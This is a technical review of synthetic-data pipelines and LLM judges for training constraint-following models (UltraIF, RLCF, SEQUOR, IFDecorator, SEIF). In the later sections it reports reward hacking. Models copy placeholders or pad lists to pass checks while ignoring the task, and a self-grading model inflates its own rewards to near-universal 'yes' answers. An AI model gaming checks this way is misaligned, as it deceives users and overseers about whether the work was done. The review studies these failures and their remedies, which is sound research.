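The paper suggests two reasons why failure-based checklists do better. Their questions are more detailed and objective, and they may give the model new information, since it has already been trained to follow instructions as written. The importance weights may also account for some of the difference, since the paper describes them only for the failure-based method.

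The comparison with the bottom row seems more important. The same large judge made the model slightly worse on all three benchmarks when it gave an overall rating, but better when it used a failure-based checklist. Distilling knowledge from a larger model can't explain the difference, because the larger model was the same in both cases.

Viswanathan and colleagues also compared checklists with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give each response a single score. Training with the Skywork reward model raised InFoBench to 82.0 but lowered strict IFEval to 68.0 and FollowBench to 69.5. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, Skywork had a win rate of 44.8%, against 36.2% for RLCF. The paper's title, "Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models", is therefore fair for prompts with constraints but too strong for general chat.

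The programs' contribution is less certain. For the model in the table, leaving them out lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8. But when Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a version with no previous instruction training, RLCF scored 51.7 with the programs and 55.3 without them. Ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat's own responses scored slightly higher on FollowBench, at 55.8, but lower than RLCF on IFEval and, narrowly, on InFoBench.

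### How often judges get the answer right

All of these methods depend on a judge's answers. To test how reliable those answers are, Ferraz and colleagues built EvalJudge from their hand-checked RealInstruct prompts. Mistral answered about half the prompts and Vicuna the rest, which gave 982 constraints to check across 294 responses. The responses met 81.4% of the constraints.

Because 81.4% of the constraints were met, a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 81.4% of the time without finding a single broken constraint. Ferraz and colleagues therefore report F1 scores. The F1 for broken constraints combines the share of broken constraints that a judge finds with the share of the constraints it flags that are actually broken, and a low value for either lowers the score. The overall score in the table averages this F1 with the F1 for met constraints.

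| Who answered | Overall F1 | F1 on broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, first group | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Crowd workers, second group | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time, with reasoning | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one at a time, no reasoning | 72.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all at once, with reasoning | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral, trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo | 63.3 | 39.5 |
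| Mistral, one at a time, with reasoning | 53.7 | 21.9 |
| "Yes" every time | 44.9 | 0.0 |

At its best, GPT-4-Turbo was about as good as the weaker group of crowd workers, and it cost $8.30 instead of $300. It did much worse when it had to judge all of a prompt's constraints together. UltraIF's judge also handles several questions in one call. It receives the prompt, the response and the list of questions, and returns an explanation and a YES or NO for each. Explaining first probably helps, but answering the questions together may make it somewhat less accurate.

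The crowd workers weren't very reliable either. Agreement between the two groups was only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Ferraz and colleagues used their own labels as the correct answers, and rechecked the 28.3% of cases where the crowd workers and the GPT-4 models didn't all agree. Some constraints probably have no clearly correct answer. For example, it's unclear whether one joke makes a post "funny".

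The models in that test are now old. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ComplexBench, is a larger test with newer judges. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. When a script couldn't do the checking, two people labelled each response independently and a third made spot checks. On a similar F1 score for broken constraints, people got 74.4 and the best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, got 68.1.

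The judges in the training pipelines did far worse. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, RLCF's judge, scored 25.1 on broken constraints and 84.0 on met ones. A judge that nearly always answered "yes" would get roughly the same scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraIF's judge in one of its two setups, scored 29.7. UltraIF's other judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wasn't in the test, but its successor, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored 33.5.

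It is a little surprising that training on such judgements works. The judge in RLCF has an easier task than the one in this test, because it gives graded scores, and these only need to identify the better of two responses that differ a lot. Occasional wrong preferences may also cancel out over 52,000 pairs. For UltraIF, An and colleagues found that training without the filter lowered scores, which is direct evidence that even a flawed judge is better than none.

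Wen and colleagues found that judges had the most trouble with style and with constraints that describe a situation, and less with numbers and format. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that their judge was worst at counting. The results may differ because newer judges reason at length before answering. When Wen and colleagues turned off this reasoning in the open model GLM-4.6, the agreement between its ranking of responses and the correct ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.28. A majority vote over five answers raised the agreement to 0.48 but hardly helped Qwen-3-32B.

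Training can also improve a judge. *AdvancedIF* reports that a judge's F1 score against human labels was 0.656 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.728 after further reinforcement learning. Still, results can depend on the choice of judge. Xu and colleagues saw scores on ComplexIF move by 5 to 9 points when they changed judges.

### SEQUOR's test and what it leaves out

*SEQUOR* reports a much more encouraging result. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, write two responses to each pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. Four open models then judged the responses.

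The team chose GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as SEQUOR's judge. It accepted 88.3% of the responses written to comply and wrongly passed only 0.7% of those written to violate. The other three judges accepted between 84.9% and 91.1% of the compliant responses and wrongly passed between 1.3% and 1.7% of the violating ones. If anything, these judges were too strict, while RLCF's judge seems to accept nearly everything.

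The test was easier in at least two ways. First, a model told to break a rule will usually break it blatantly. A filter has to catch the smaller failures that tend to occur when a model is told to follow the rule, such as writing one sentence too many. Second, the constraints were easy to judge, because the team had already removed any on which three judges, including GPT-oss-120B itself, disagreed too often. This took out requests like "Write a creative response", which real users do make.

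Some "compliant" responses may also have failed their constraints, because a model told to satisfy a constraint doesn't always do so, and the team checked only a subset of the responses by hand. GPT-oss-120B would have been right to reject those responses, so the 88.3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

### How errors add up over several questions

A pipeline that keeps a response only if every answer is "yes" gives the judge several chances to make a mistake. Suppose a response meets all its constraints, the judge recognises each with probability 0.883, and its errors are independent. The chance that the response survives $n$ questions is

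$$P(\text{survives}) = 0.883^n$$

About 69% of good responses pass every check with three questions, about 54% with five, and about 29% with ten. Filtering therefore removes most of the good responses to prompts with many constraints, so the dataset will tend to contain fewer of the hard cases it was meant to supply unless the pipeline generates more responses for those prompts.

Few bad responses pass. A response that breaks one of three constraints passes with probability $0.007 \times 0.883^2$, or about 0.5%. If half the responses were good and half had one such failure, more than 99% of those that passed would be good. The main drawback of a strict judge is the computing time it requires.

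These figures assume that every response written to comply did so, and that the judge's errors on different questions are independent. If 5% of the responses had failed to comply and the judge had correctly rejected them, it would have accepted about 93% of the good responses on a single question, and 80% would survive three questions. The judge's errors may also be correlated, because a judge that misreads a response or is biased against it may answer "no" to several questions at once. If its errors always coincided, 88% of good responses would survive instead of 69%, so the real figure is probably between the two.

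A lenient judge gives the opposite result. One that accepts 95% of met constraints but also passes 40% of broken ones would keep 86% of the good responses to a three-constraint prompt, and 36% of those that break one constraint. These numbers are invented, but the F1 scores of the older open models suggest that UltraIF's and RLCF's judges are closer to this. In that case, bad training examples are more of a concern than discarded good ones.

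Averaging the answers, as RLCF does, loses fewer good responses than requiring a "yes" to all of them. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, worked out when averaging gives a better signal for reinforcement learning than a single overall verdict. If the judge's errors are independent, the variance of an average over $K$ questions is at most $1/(4K)$, so the noise shrinks as the checklist grows. The benefit is smaller when errors tend to occur together. The drawback of averaging is that a response that meets two constraints out of three gets about two-thirds of the reward even though it has failed.

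For responses that meet every constraint, Dash and colleagues prove that averaging is at least as good, provided the judge recognises a single met constraint as reliably as it recognises a fully correct response. For responses that fail somewhere, they can guarantee an improvement only if

$$(f + (a - f)\,\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le F$$

Here $a$ is the share of met constraints that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of broken ones it passes. $\Delta$ is the fraction of constraints that the response meets, and $F$ is how often a single overall verdict would wrongly pass the response. Dash and colleagues use different symbols. With SEQUOR's figures ($a = 0.883$ and $f = 0.007$) and a response that meets two of three constraints, the left side is about 0.43. The guarantee therefore applies only if an overall verdict would wrongly pass at least 43% of such near misses. Below that rate,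 averaging might still help, but it isn't certain to.

Partial credit is less of a problem in RLCF because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. A near miss becomes the preferred example only if the other response scored lower. The model may still learn to imitate near misses when neither response is fully correct, which will be common for prompts with many constraints. *AdvancedIF* avoids partial credit by rewarding only responses that meet every criterion.

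Dash and colleagues raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points with rewards that came only from an LLM judge's answers to checklists. They also tried having the model judge itself while it trained. Since the same parameters wrote and graded the responses, the model could raise its reward by grading more generously. It ended up answering "yes" to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on correctly labelled judgements and penalising it for inflated "yes" answers. UltraIF's smaller judge comes from the same model family as the model in training, but An and colleagues keep the judge fixed, so it can't become more lenient during training.

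## Recombining the parts into harder prompts

An and colleagues built the composer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the Llama model that did the splitting. They fine-tuned it on the 200,000 pairs from that step.

### Learning the split in reverse

The composer has to put back what the splitter removed. Given "Recommend me ten Chinese books", it must produce the full prompt and the question about Shakespeare's tone:

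$$x_i \to (X, q_i)$$

The input doesn't show which constraint is missing. Another user might have asked for the ten books in a table, or for books suited to a twelve-year-old, so training can only make the composer more likely to add the kinds of constraint that ShareGPT users attached to similar requests. This is presumably what An and colleagues mean when they write that UltraIF captures the distribution of real instructions, and it is their main reason for training a composer instead of asking a large model to make a prompt harder. They don't compare the composer with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adding constraints to the same prompts without this training, so it isn't clear how much the training contributes.

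The composer rewrites the whole prompt with the constraint worked in, rather than outputting the constraint separately. In four of the six published examples, the addition is a phrase or clause inside an existing sentence. For instance, a request for a homepage for a translation business becomes a request for one "in wordpress". In the other two, it is a new sentence. Rewriting should give fairly natural prompts, but it could drop or change part of the original, and UltraIF has no step to catch that.

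The composer also never learns to return a prompt unchanged, because the splitter rejected prompts without constraints, so every correct training pair adds at least one. For example, the composer adds a request for a five-paragraph explanation to "What is the meaning of life?", although few people who ask that question probably care about the number of paragraphs.

### Adding one constraint after another

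Once trained, the composer can work on prompts that nobody has split. Its output can also serve as its next input, and the check questions accumulate. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's:

$$\text{composer}(x^{(n)}) \to (x^{(n+1)}, q^{(n+1)}), \qquad Q^{(n+1)} = Q^{(n)} \cup \{q^{(n+1)}\}$$

$x^{(0)}$ is the seed prompt, $x^{(n)}$ is the prompt after $n$ rounds, and $Q^{(n)}$ is the set of questions so far, which starts out empty. The seed and first round in this table come from An and colleagues, with the wording shortened. The second round is invented.

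| Round | Text added to the prompt | Check question added |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | I'm visiting Okinawa from April 7th to April 10th. What do you recommend? | None |
| 1 | I'd like to focus on nature, food and local culture. | Do the recommended activities focus on nature, food and local culture? |
| 2 (invented) | Put your suggestions in a table. | Are the suggestions in a table? |

After two rounds, the prompt has two new constraints and a response has to pass two check questions. Three rounds gave the best results in tests by An and colleagues.

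The main experiments used 10,000 seed prompts from ShareGPT. A larger run added about 10,000 from No Robots, a dataset written by skilled annotators, and 150,000 from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset. Most of the prompts in the larger run therefore started from model-written text, and any resemblance to real requests depends heavily on what the composer learned from ShareGPT.

### Constraints that no question covers

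Under the equations, the accumulated questions need to cover only what the composer added, though An and colleagues don't discuss this. $Q^{(0)}$ is empty, and no later step adds questions about the seed's own constraints. A response to the Okinawa prompt could therefore recommend a food festival on April 20th, or lay out a two-week tour, and still pass both questions. It could then become a training example that teaches a model to ignore travel dates.

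The horror-film prompt has the same problem. The user asked for a scene "in great detail", but the only check question is about a gothic atmosphere, so three eerie sentences would pass.

This may matter less in practice. The model that writes the responses gets the whole prompt and an instruction to follow its constraints strictly, so most responses will probably respect the dates. The judge also sees the whole prompt and might flag a wrong date, although nobody asks it to. Sometimes a check question also happens to cover part of the seed. For example, one user wanted an HTML form with form tags, the composer added three named input fields, and the check question covers both.

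Still, Ferraz and colleagues' reviewers found constraints in 30% of the ShareGPT requests they read. If the seeds are similar, about 3,000 of the 10,000 in the main experiments have at least one constraint that the questions may not cover. Splitting the seeds first and starting the list with their own questions would fix this. UltraIF already has the instructions for this step, and it would take only a few extra model calls per seed.

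### What other pipelines keep from real prompts

Four later projects also start from existing prompts but keep different parts of them. *SEQUOR* moves constraints from their original requests to new ones. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, model new requests on real ones to build the SynthQuestions dataset. *IFDECORATOR* adds constraints to whole prompts, as UltraIF does, but selects the results by difficulty. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, train a model to write constraints that another model fails to meet.

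| Method | What it keeps from real prompts | What it selects or trains for |
|---|---|---|
| UltraIF | Whole prompts, and the kinds of constraint that users add | Resemblance to users' own constraints |
| SEQUOR | Constraints without their requests | Constraints that suit most tasks, take effort to follow and are easy to judge |
| SynthQuestions | Examples of who asks for what, and why | High quality scores and varied topics |
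| IFDecorator | Whole prompts, with checks for their soft constraints | Prompts that a model sometimes gets right but usually doesn't |
| SEIF | Very little | Constraints that the current model fails |

SEQUOR is a benchmark, but its method would work for training data too. The team left out content constraints from the start because these were harder to extract and rarely carry over to other tasks. That left constraints on language, style, format and numbers. The three main filters each used 100 tasks and the same three large models as judges:

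1. Every judge had to find that the constraint suited at least 70% of the tasks. "Answer in at most 100 words" is widely applicable, while a demand for a Python function makes sense only for programming.
2. Models had to break the constraint when nobody mentioned it. Small models answered the tasks without seeing the constraint, and every judge had to find it unmet in at least 70% of the responses.
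3. The judges had to agree with each other. Models answered the tasks with the constraint included, and all three judges had to give the same verdict at least 70% of the time.

The surviving pool has 1,446 constraints. Little of the Shakespeare example would be in it, because "Chinese books" is about content and "ten books" suits only requests for books. The tone constraint remains, but the judges might not agree about it.

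SEQUOR's new tasks come from 200 invented people. A model planned daily activities to suit each person's job and interests, then wrote 50 questions the person might ask an assistant during those activities. Templates attach randomly drawn constraints to these questions, so a nurse's question about night shifts could come with an instruction to be snarky. That constraint came from a real user, but probably not with a question like the nurse's. UltraIF's composer is meant to learn which constraints go with which requests. SEQUOR gives this up in exchange for constraints that are reusable and easier to check.

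The constraints that remain are still hard to follow over a long conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models tested, had to follow three of them throughout 50 turns. By the last turn, it met all three less than 60% of the time.

SynthQuestions discards both the requests and the constraints. Zhu and colleagues pooled 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They describe all seven as human data, but their survey of synthetic datasets also includes one of them, UltraChat. After cleaning the data and removing near-duplicates, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score the opening prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity and technical accuracy. About 29,000 prompts met all seven criteria.

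For each of these, they searched the web for a page on the prompt's main concepts and asked Llama to guess who sent the prompt and why, which the logs rarely record.

To make new prompts, Zhu and colleagues reversed the process. They gave a smaller Llama model a web page and had it invent a person with a reason to use the information, then write that person's request. They used the analysed real prompts only as worked examples. One page describes a laboratory method for finding several mutations at once in thyroid samples. For this page, Llama invented a medical researcher who asks how to design a diagnostic tool that uses the method and addresses the limits of current tests, including their high rate of false negatives. Using the method and addressing those limits are requirements in a loose sense, but they come from the researcher's situation instead of a list of constraint types. Zhu and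 colleagues did not generate check questions for them.

Zhu and colleagues then discarded prompts that scored below three out of seven and took the best from each topic until they had a million. To test whether the invented situations help, they trained models on 100,000 prompts made with and without them. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 15.6 with the situations and between 10.6 and 10.9 without. A larger model wrote the prompts without situations, so a weaker prompt writer can't explain the lower score. But that version left out the web page, the user and the motive together, so the missing pages alone might account for the difference.

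The evidence for following explicit constraints is weaker. Llama-3-8B scored 57 on IFEval after training on the full million, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 74. The comparison is uneven, though, because Meta used preference training and over ten times as much data.

### Measuring difficulty by letting a model try

UltraIF treats prompts with more constraints as harder. IFDecorator found this to be only roughly true, since its data include prompts with few constraints that a model usually fails and prompts with many that it handles well. IFDecorator therefore measured difficulty by having a model attempt each prompt several times.

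They started with 341,000 prompts from public datasets. Only a minority were real user prompts, since 200,000 came from the synthetic OpenHermes 2.5 and only 51,000 from ShareGPT. After removing duplicates and unclear prompts, they drew a random sample of 21,000. A model split each prompt into a task, its constraints and any input text, and wrote yes/no checks for the soft constraints it found. These checks cover many of the seed constraints that UltraIF's questions can miss.

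The pipeline then adds constraints and the matching checks together, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers the new prompt eight times. A prompt stays in the dataset if

$$0 < \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} V(r_j) \le 0.5$$

where $V(r_j)$ is 1 if response $r_j$ passes every check and 0 otherwise. In other words, between one and four of the eight responses must succeed. The limits suit reinforcement learning, which needs both good and bad responses to the same prompt. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison.

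Prompts outside the range go back for another attempt, up to five rounds in total. In round $n$, a model adds up to $n$ constraints on content, situation or style, and a program adds up to $3n$ constraints of the types in IFEval. By the fifth round, a prompt could have 20 additions.

At the end, 7,324 prompts were in the range and 10,772 had no successful response. So many may have been too hard because, in the published algorithm, each attempt starts again from the seed and adds more than the last one did, even when the last version was already too difficult. The team dropped the prompts with no successful response, then removed mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks because the checks couldn't verify the answers. That left 3,625 prompts for training.

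Eight attempts are also too few to identify an impossible prompt with confidence. A model that answers a prompt correctly one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts ($0.9^8$). Some of the 10,772 were probably difficult prompts that would have been useful for training a stronger model.

The team trained several models on the 3,625 prompts with reinforcement learning. The scores below are the percentage of prompts whose responses met every constraint, with strict scoring on IFEval.

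| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | FollowBench before | FollowBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 83.7 | 52.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.5 | 87.4 | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.9 | 80.2 | 53.5 | 56.5 |

The IFEval gains are large for so few prompts, but the training data include the same types of constraint as the test, so FollowBench is the fairer measure. The gains there are three to four points, and they are uneven. The 7B Qwen model improved on format and style but fell from 57.6 to 48.8 on content constraints. Selecting by difficulty seems to help, since the same model reached only 79.1 on IFEval when the team skipped that step.

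The team also tested a released UltraIF model, which scored 38.6 on IFEval, far below the results An and colleagues reported. The model also did badly on some unrelated tests, so the cause may be a mismatch in the team's prompt format.

### Models that satisfy the checks and ignore the request

A prompt with many checks gives a model more ways to earn a reward without doing the task. IFDecorator gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A program that looks for the brackets will accept `<<title>>`, so a model can copy the placeholder instead of writing a title.

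The team's remedy is an *intent check*, in which a judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it, without going through the individual constraints. A response gets a reward only if it passes this check and all the others. The universal requirement in RLCF has much the same purpose, but it is one weighted item among several, not a condition for getting any reward.

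To test whether this worked, the team wrote trap prompts designed to elicit four kinds of shortcut: copying placeholders, filling lists with dummy entries, repeating a word or letter to reach a count, and copying section markers. These prompts were not used in training. With the intent check, the model took a shortcut on 7.60% of them, down from 14.53%. When programs did all the checking during training, the rate peaked at 65.7%.

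Without the intent check, the IFEval score rose to 90.0, higher than any score the team reports with the check. A model can evidently gain points on IFEval by following the constraints literally while neglecting the task, so large gains reported on that benchmark alone are a reason for caution. The trap prompts detect only the four shortcuts that the team had already thought of.

### Training the constraint writer to cause failures

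In IFDecorator, the model that adds constraints stays the same throughout. Ren and colleagues train theirs. Two copies of the same model take turns: one learns to add constraints that the other can't meet, and the other then learns to meet them. A further copy judges the answers, and another looks for conflicts. The constraint writer's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - A & \text{if the filter finds no conflict} \\ 0 & \text{if it finds one} \end{cases}$$

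where $A$ is the share of constraints that the answer meets. The answering model's reward is $A$.

Very little of this comes from real use. The 5,120 seeds come from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote, and from two collections of language tasks, one of them model-generated. For each seed, the writer adds either soft or hard constraints, drawing on lists of 25 soft types and 24 hard types. The writer isn't rewarded for choosing constraints that a person would want.

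Making a prompt harder can also teach a model to make things up. The task in one seed is to turn four facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The restaurant is called Midsummer House, serves Indian food, has a low customer rating and is near the Café Rouge. In the first round, the writer asked for a single sentence of at least 20 words with two names highlighted. By the third, it asked for specific adjectives for the ambience and the quality of service, the past tense, and no more than 30 words. The facts don't mention the ambience, so a model that follows this constraint has to invent a description.

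After three rounds, the method had raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores from 73.9 to 78.6 on IFEval with loose scoring, and from 55.1 to 59.0 on FollowBench. When Ren and colleagues left the constraint writer untrained, the scores were 75.9 and 56.1, so more than half of each gain came from adapting the constraints to the answering model. In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's responses 62.8% of the time and the original model's 19.7%.

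The judge is a copy of the model in training. Ren and colleagues freeze the copy during each stage of training and replace it only between rounds, which may help avoid the collapse that Dash and colleagues saw when a model graded itself. The judge's agreement with human labels stayed at 73% to 74% over the three rounds, so it doesn't seem to have become more lenient.

### Constraints that contradict each other

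Any added constraint might conflict with an existing one. An and colleagues argue that UltraIF doesn't need to check for this because its constraints resemble those that people write. They also report that 85% of the data generated for supervised fine-tuning passed the check questions. If two checked constraints contradict each other, no response should pass both checks, so a high pass rate suggests such conflicts are uncommon.

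However, the pass rate can't reveal a conflict with the seed, because the pipeline never checks one side of the conflict. Suppose the composer adds a 50-word limit to the horror scene that the user wanted "in great detail". A 50-word response passes the length check, but no question covers detail. UltraIF's weak judges could also pass responses to prompts that are impossible to satisfy.

SynthQuestions has no conflict check either, but it has less need for one. A model writes each request all at once to suit a single situation, so the parts are more likely to fit together than constraints added one at a time. The quality score may also remove some muddled requests.

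IFDecorator first removes contradictory seeds with a general quality check. After that, it relies on the pass rate and drops any prompt for which all eight responses fail, whether the prompt is contradictory or just very difficult. This works well when two hard constraints conflict, since no text can pass both a program that checks for only capitals and one that checks for only lowercase. With soft constraints, the judge can make mistakes. If it wrongly passed 5% of the responses that should fail, a contradictory prompt would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one pass in eight attempts ($1 - 0.95^8$) and staying in the dataset.

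SEQUOR checked conflicts more thoroughly. It drew constraints in sets of three and paired each set with 100 tasks. All three judges had to agree that the constraints were compatible for at least 70% of the tasks. Four models then attempted the tasks, and the judges had to agree that at least one response met all three constraints, again for at least 70% of the tasks. This left 948 sets. A response that meets the constraints is better evidence of compatibility than the judges' opinion that one should exist, although a set can still conflict on up to 30% of tasks. The procedure takes a lot of computation, but SEQUOR can reuse each set on many tasks. UltraIF would have to repeat the test for every prompt, because its constraints are specific to each one.

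SEIF needs a conflict check the most. Its constraint writer earns the highest reward when the answering model meets none of the constraints, and an impossible prompt is an easy way to cause failures. IFDecorator doesn't have this incentive because its range excludes prompts that always fail. Ren and colleagues also include "contradictory constraints" among the 25 soft types, with the example of a five-character quotation of 1,000 words, so the filter has to remove a kind of prompt that the writer is encouraged to produce.

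The filter's instructions distinguish contradictions from difficult combinations. An all-lowercase text whose second paragraph must begin with "Agreement" is a contradiction, because the word needs a capital. A 100-word book review that has to cover three plot points and two characters is difficult but possible. To reject a prompt, the filter must name the constraints that exclude each other. Ren and colleagues tested it on 400 prompts, half of which had conflicts added by hand, and it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

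The filter made a large difference even though it is wrong one time in five. Without it, Ren and colleagues' trained 7B model scored 3.2 points lower on IFEval, 4.1 lower on FollowBench and 6.0 lower on CFBench, another test with many constraints per prompt. On the last two, the model scored slightly lower than it had before training. UltraIF's composer isn't rewarded for writing impossible prompts and probably produces far fewer of them, but An and colleagues haven't measured how many.

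## Filtering responses, training on them, and what UltraIF found

The composer supplies harder prompts and check questions, but training also needs responses. In UltraIF, a language model writes several responses to each prompt and then judges them. An and colleagues call this model the supervisor. It is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in one setup and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the other. Both setups train Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. Meta released all three models in July 2024, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so UltraIF's results come from models that are now more than two years old.

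### From several responses to a training example

The supervisor's instructions call for a clear and concise answer that strictly follows the prompt's constraints. They also ban opening phrases such as "Here is the answer", which affects the results. The supervisor then answers the check questions in a separate call.

In the Okinawa example, the two added constraints are a focus on nature, food and local culture, and a table format. A table of hikes, food markets and museums passes both check questions, while the same suggestions written as paragraphs fail the question about the table. The pipeline needs only the table for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it keeps both responses for preference training, with the table as the *chosen* response and the paragraphs as the *rejected* one.

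An and colleagues don't report how many responses they sample for each prompt, or how they choose when several pass. They estimate that the process ideally takes three or four model calls, so the number is probably small. More samples might produce a passing response for some of the harder prompts. When Peng and colleagues gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, the success rate rose by more than 20%.

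### Three rounds of preference training

The main experiments use 10,000 examples for SFT and then 8,000 preference pairs. An and colleagues divide the preference training into three rounds and have the composer make the prompts harder each time. Each round starts from the previous round's model, and DPO measures change against a frozen copy of that model.

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, that change is

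$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the frozen copy's probability, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. Researchers call $r(y)$ the response's reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. The DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

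$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training lowers this loss by widening the gap between the two rewards.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards. Rewards of 1 and −1 give a loss of about 0.13, and so do rewards of −3 and −5. In the second case, the model has become less likely to write the good response, and the lost probability has gone to other responses that nobody checked. An and colleagues saw this in the third round, when the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell below zero.

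They therefore switched to a different loss for that round, called NCA (from "noise contrastive alignment"):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\Big[\log \sigma(r(y_c)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r(y_c)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r(y_r))\Big]$$

This loss depends on each reward separately. The first term pushes the chosen response's reward up, and the last pushes the rejected response's reward down. The middle term limits how far the chosen response's reward rises, so the loss is lowest when that reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The two cases that have the same loss under DPO have losses of 1.13 and 3.08 here, and training moves the model away from the second.

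The table shows the scores after each round with the 70B supervisor.

| Stage | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.97 | 22.29 | 42.2 |
| Round 1, DPO | 55.45 | 24.38 | 42.2 |
| Round 2, DPO | 55.08 | 26.28 | 47.2 |
| Round 3, DPO | 56.75 | 26.11 | 45.7 |
| Round 3, NCA | 58.22 | 26.55 | 49.5 |

The third round of DPO hurt performance less than one might expect from the falling rewards. LiveBench scores dropped by 1.5 points and Multi-IF scores by a fraction of a point, while IFEval scores rose. NCA still did better on all three. An and colleagues don't report using NCA from the start or running three rounds on equally difficult prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from harder prompts and how much from longer training.

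### Unmodified prompts as a control

To test whether the added constraints help, An and colleagues compare UltraIF with a model trained on 10,000 unmodified ShareGPT prompts. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because UltraIF's seed prompts come from the same log. The other baselines are Evol-Instruct, Conifer (which also uses a language model to complicate existing instructions) and AutoIF, which adds constraints that code can check. Conifer has 13,000 training examples and the others have 10,000. The FollowBench column gives the share of individual constraints met.

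| Training data | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | LiveBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ShareGPT | 43.99 | 54.34 | 81.56 | 33.2 | 59.59 |
| Evol-Instruct | 41.96 | 45.66 | 75.74 | 44.9 | 43.87 |
| Conifer | 46.40 | 51.02 | 75.73 | 45.6 | 52.42 |
| AutoIF | 47.13 | 56.93 | 80.62 | 40.5 | 60.41 |
| UltraIF, SFT | 53.97 | 58.59 | 81.91 | 42.2 | 59.50 |
| UltraIF, SFT and preference training | 58.22 | 65.25 | 83.56 | 49.5 | 59.99 |

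Training on UltraIF's SFT data instead of unmodified prompts raised scores by ten points on strict IFEval and nine on LiveBench, both of which programs can score. InFoBench rose by only 0.35 points, or about eight questions out of 2,250, and FollowBench didn't improve. This is disappointing because UltraIF's main attraction is that it covers constraints like Shakespeare's tone, and InFoBench and FollowBench are the tests that include such constraints.

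There may have been little left to gain on InFoBench, because the model trained on unmodified prompts already scored slightly higher than Meta's instruct model, which got 81.33. That doesn't explain the FollowBench results, since Meta's model scored 63.41 there and GPT-4 scored 78.60.

Part of the IFEval gain may also come from how the responses begin. An opening like "Here are my suggestions:" can make an otherwise good response fail a strict check, and UltraIF's instructions to the supervisor ban such openings. The loose score doesn't penalize an unwanted first line, and UltraIF's advantage over unmodified prompts shrinks from 9.98 points on the strict score to 4.25 on the loose one, or from about 54 prompts to 23. An and colleagues don't say whether the same ban applied to the ShareGPT responses. The strict and loose scores differ by about ten points for the ShareGPT and AutoIF models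 but by under five for the UltraIF model after SFT, which suggests that the ban didn't apply to the ShareGPT responses.

The source of the responses is a bigger problem for the comparison with Evol-Instruct and Conifer. The results table lists both under the 70B supervisor, but An and colleagues write that they used the public datasets, which come with responses from other models. If they kept those responses, the scores partly reflect differences between the models that wrote them. The InFoBench results fit this explanation, since the Evol-Instruct and Conifer models both score about 75.7, while the ShareGPT, AutoIF and UltraIF models all score above 80.

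Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DecIF*, trained the same base model directly on the public datasets. Their models scored 39.37 on strict IFEval with Evol-Instruct and 44.36 with Conifer, each within three points of the scores in the UltraIF paper. With ShareGPT, their loose score was 42.70, nearly twelve points below An and colleagues' 54.34. So An and colleagues probably had the 70B model write new responses for the ShareGPT prompts, but not for the other two datasets. If so, the ShareGPT model is a fairly good control, but the Evol-Instruct and Conifer models are poor ones.

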